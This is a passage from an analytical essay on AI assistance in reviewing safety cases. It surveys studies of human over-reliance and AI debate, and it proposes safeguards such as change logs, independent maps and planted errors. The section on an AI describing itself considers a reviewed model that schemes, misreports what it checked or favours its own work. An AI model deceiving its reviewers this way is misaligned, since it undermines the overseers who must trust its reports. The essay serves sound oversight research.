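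On the verbal puzzles, people with maps followed wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often than people with text, and they rejected it and chose the right answer 13 points more often. These benefits came from the harder puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. But on the visual puzzles, people with maps corrected wrong reasoning 23 points less often and rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often. Wang and colleagues think abstract maps suit chains of logic but give people too little help in checking a picture.

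This is encouraging, because safety arguments are mostly verbal and often hard. But each puzzle contained everything people needed to solve it. Someone who suspected that the AI had ignored a clue could reread the puzzle, whereas a reviewer of Model M's case has no complete list of the relevant evidence. The experiment also probably included few omissions, perhaps only one. Wang and colleagues chose its five wrong items to reflect the mix of errors they had found in 60 maps of wrong answers, of which 50% drew wrong conclusions from valid evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence and 17% left out a crucial clue.

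People were more satisfied with the format that helped them less, which was text for verbal puzzles and maps for visual ones. The maps' benefit for verbal puzzles also seemed concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking, although that analysis was exploratory.

These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings. In *MeetMap* (2025), people in online meetings rated how well different tools helped them keep up with the discussion. AI-made dialogue maps averaged 2.95, human-made maps 3.05, and an AI transcript and summary 2.2. The ratings suggest that people found both kinds of map useful, but they don't measure whether the maps were accurate.

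### Checking an AI's work against its sources

Some court work resembles an audit. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a US court can rule for the company that owns the debt, but only after checking that the company's documents meet certain legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), 66 law students checked such cases, which averaged about 55 pages, against seven requirements. Some of the students, chosen at random, saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with quotes or tables from the case file. The software kept a quote only if it could find the passage in the original.

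Students with the AI judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it, and took 26% less time. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students with the AI also caught 17 of 18 defects in which a company had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, while students without it caught 11 of 18. For the other requirements, the number of defects caught by the two groups differed by at most two. Students with the AI sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

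This is strong evidence that AI can help with a review, but the law supplied the list of requirements, so the AI couldn't leave one out. Nobody has an equivalent list for Model M, although a regulator could write one.

Other studies are less encouraging. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestions. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, the public were wrong 76% of the time and tutors, despite their expertise, 66%. People without AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

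*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's answers made people more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, but didn't meaningfully help on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. This difference didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. A safety reviewer could similarly judge whether ten attempts are enough before seeing whether the AI has marked G3 as true.

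People also accept AI errors at work. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where an editor found 15 major errors in news videos. An AI tool had introduced 11 of them, which the people making the videos had accepted. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many errors they would have made without the tool.

Making people more suspicious of an AI may not change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 NASA researchers a display that broke an AI's answers into claims and matched them to evidence in four papers. It flagged unsupported claims in the answers and claims in the papers that the answers had left out. The researchers trusted the AI less with this display than with ordinary source links (3.7 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). But when they edited AI-written drafts,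 they kept about as much of the text with the display as with the links.

The experiment measured how much the researchers changed the text, not whether their changes were correct, so keeping the text may sometimes have been reasonable. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning to use the display may have distracted people from the writing. It would be useful to test this display for accuracy because it is designed to show omissions directly, though it could miss some too. The software recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in other texts.

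### AI critics and debates

An AI can also criticise a map that someone else maintains. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find errors in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

An AI critic may raise points that people would have missed. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups with an AI bot raised roughly 10% more distinct arguments than groups without one. This is some evidence that AI can reduce omissions, though it doesn't show that the extra arguments were good.

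A critique can also narrow people's thinking. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a research paper using the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, but if this happens often, reviewers who share an AI critique may agree because they have read the same objections, and somebody could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

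Two AIs can argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on such debates with 507 people, using scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. In the comparison condition, the participant questioned one copy that defended a single statement, which could be true or false.

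| What people used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The researchers calculated the voting results from the individual judgements. Discussing the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's judgements of claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser made them 1.3% worse.

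An AI-maintained map with no opposing argument resembles the single adviser. For Model M, a developer or auditor could have a second AI argue that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, which would give that AI a reason to mention the number of attempts. But somebody has to choose G3 for debate, and two copies of one model may overlook the same problem. Even after the debates, individual judges were wrong more than 40% of the time.

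### REASON

IARPA, the agency behind CREATE, is funding a different kind of assistance, planned software that IARPA's *REASON* compares to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. The analyst still writes the report, but during drafting the AI suggests further evidence, including contrary evidence, and comments on strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. According to SAM Daily (2023), a site that reprints US government notices, the comments should enable analysts to "substantially improve the argumentation".

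IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the example of "Curveball", a source who invented claims about mobile biological weapons facilities in Iraq. Analysts had discounted or ignored contrary evidence. An AI that pointed out such evidence could prevent a similar mistake if it had access to the evidence and the analyst took its comment seriously.

The same arrangement could also work for safety reviewers. A reviewer would write an assessment of Model M's case, and the AI might then comment that the assessment accepts G3 without giving the number of attempts. The AI would influence the reviewer's view of the argument less than if it had drawn the map.

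IARPA planned to run REASON for nearly four years and have an independent team test whether it led to better reports. IARPA doesn't appear to have published any results. They would be particularly valuable because the independent tests of CREATE produced no usable data.

### When the AI describes itself

A developer will probably want its best model to maintain the map, and that may be the model under review, which would create a conflict of interest. Suppose the safety case argues that the model isn't scheming. A reviewer can rely on the model's map only if the model reports honestly, which is part of what the safety case has to establish. GSN forbids a goal from supporting itself, but the diagram wouldn't show this circularity.

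A map can mislead reviewers even if the AI maintaining it isn't scheming. If the AI updating Model M's map couldn't open the new logs, left G2 marked as true and didn't mention the problem, the reviewer would assume that the AI had checked the logs.

A model may also be lenient with its own work. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, an AI scrutinised its own critique and critiques by people. It flagged several problems in the human ones and apparently treated its own more favourably. This was one small example, and the human critiques may have been worse.

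Using a closely related model, such as the developer's previous one, only partly solves the problem, because the two models probably share much of their training and may have the same blind spots. A model from another company would be more independent, but the developer might be unwilling to show it confidential test logs. An older, weaker model might be less able to deceive but would probably miss more.

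Whichever model the developer uses, an outside auditor should see its instructions, which should tell it to preserve every unanswered objection.

### Safeguards for an AI-maintained map

#### Exact source passages

Showing the source passage beside each item should mainly reduce errors of commission. In the court experiment, students could check each recommendation against the relevant part of the file. According to a summary by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong, while checkable sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

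Jain and colleagues found something similar when people checked the accuracy of sentences written by an AI. They tried ten forms of assistance on the 280 sentences about which their fact-checking AI was least confident. On these, people working alone were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Search results and quotes helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong, but adding the AI's verdict and confidence led them to over-rely on the AI. This suggests hiding the "true" label on G2 until the reviewer has read the passage from the logs. The benefit may not last, though, because as people gained practice, even the search results and quotes stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed people more towards an answer became harmful.

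Adding quotes to a map won't supply a missing defeater. An accurate quote from the report about prompts and tools could even make G3 look stronger, when the problem is that the report doesn't cover the number of attempts.

#### A log of changes

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a mapping system in which the AI can propose changes but a person has to accept them. The system also records each item's source and whether it came from a document or was added later. With these rules, the AI couldn't remove D1 from Model M's map without somebody's approval. Vink and colleagues tried the system with four experts, but didn't test whether it helped anyone find errors.

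If an AI makes hundreds of changes to a map, reviewers may approve them out of habit, so the change log should list deleted objections and changes from "unsupported" to "true" first. Ordinary software should keep the log, because an AI that wrote its own could leave out the same things it left off the map. Even a complete log wouldn't show doubts that nobody had added to the map.

#### A second map made independently

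A second map could expose that kind of omission, much as comparing sketches by different reviewers could.

The makers of the two maps should be as different as possible. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate after reading it. When the panels contained different models with different assigned backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. With seven copies of one model, it fell from 51% to 48%, possibly by chance. Judging a debate is a different task from drawing a map, but copies of one model seem to be a poor substitute for independent reviewers. Mapping everything twice would take a lot of work, so a reviewer could limit the second map to the main claims and the steps between them.

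#### Writing down doubts first

Reviewers can protect their own thinking by listing their doubts before they see the AI's map. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives a theoretical argument for doing this in safety engineering. He assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of safety issues and an AI finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, several things reduce the chance of finding an issue that the AI missed: the list narrows the engineer's thinking (0.8), checking it leaves only 30% of the effort for looking elsewhere (0.3), the engineer drops some findings that the AI didn't make (0.7), and managers allow less time (0.6). The chance is then:

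0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.09

Together, the engineer and the AI would find about 68% of the issues (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09), fewer than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, Siddique's figure is 90%.

Siddique chose these numbers for illustration, and the comparison isn't quite fair because he includes the loss of time only in the first calculation. With the same loss in the second, the engineer would find 51% of the issues before consulting the AI, and the total would be about 67%. On these assumptions, writing down doubts first helps only if reviewers have enough time to do it properly.

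#### Planted errors

Experimenters can measure reviewers' attention by planting errors in a copy of the map. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports a similar test with AI-written plans and drafts. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors, and people's judgements were generally less accurate on those than on the other two.

Someone other than the AI should plant the test errors in the map and keep a record of them, so that nobody bases the real decision on the altered map. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, the total number of real errors is roughly 9 / 0.6 = 15, which would leave six undiscovered. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but unstated assumptions are probably harder to find.

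The test should include false labels as well as deleted objections such as D1, with a separate score for each. A reviewer could catch nearly every false label by checking the sources and still miss most of the deletions.
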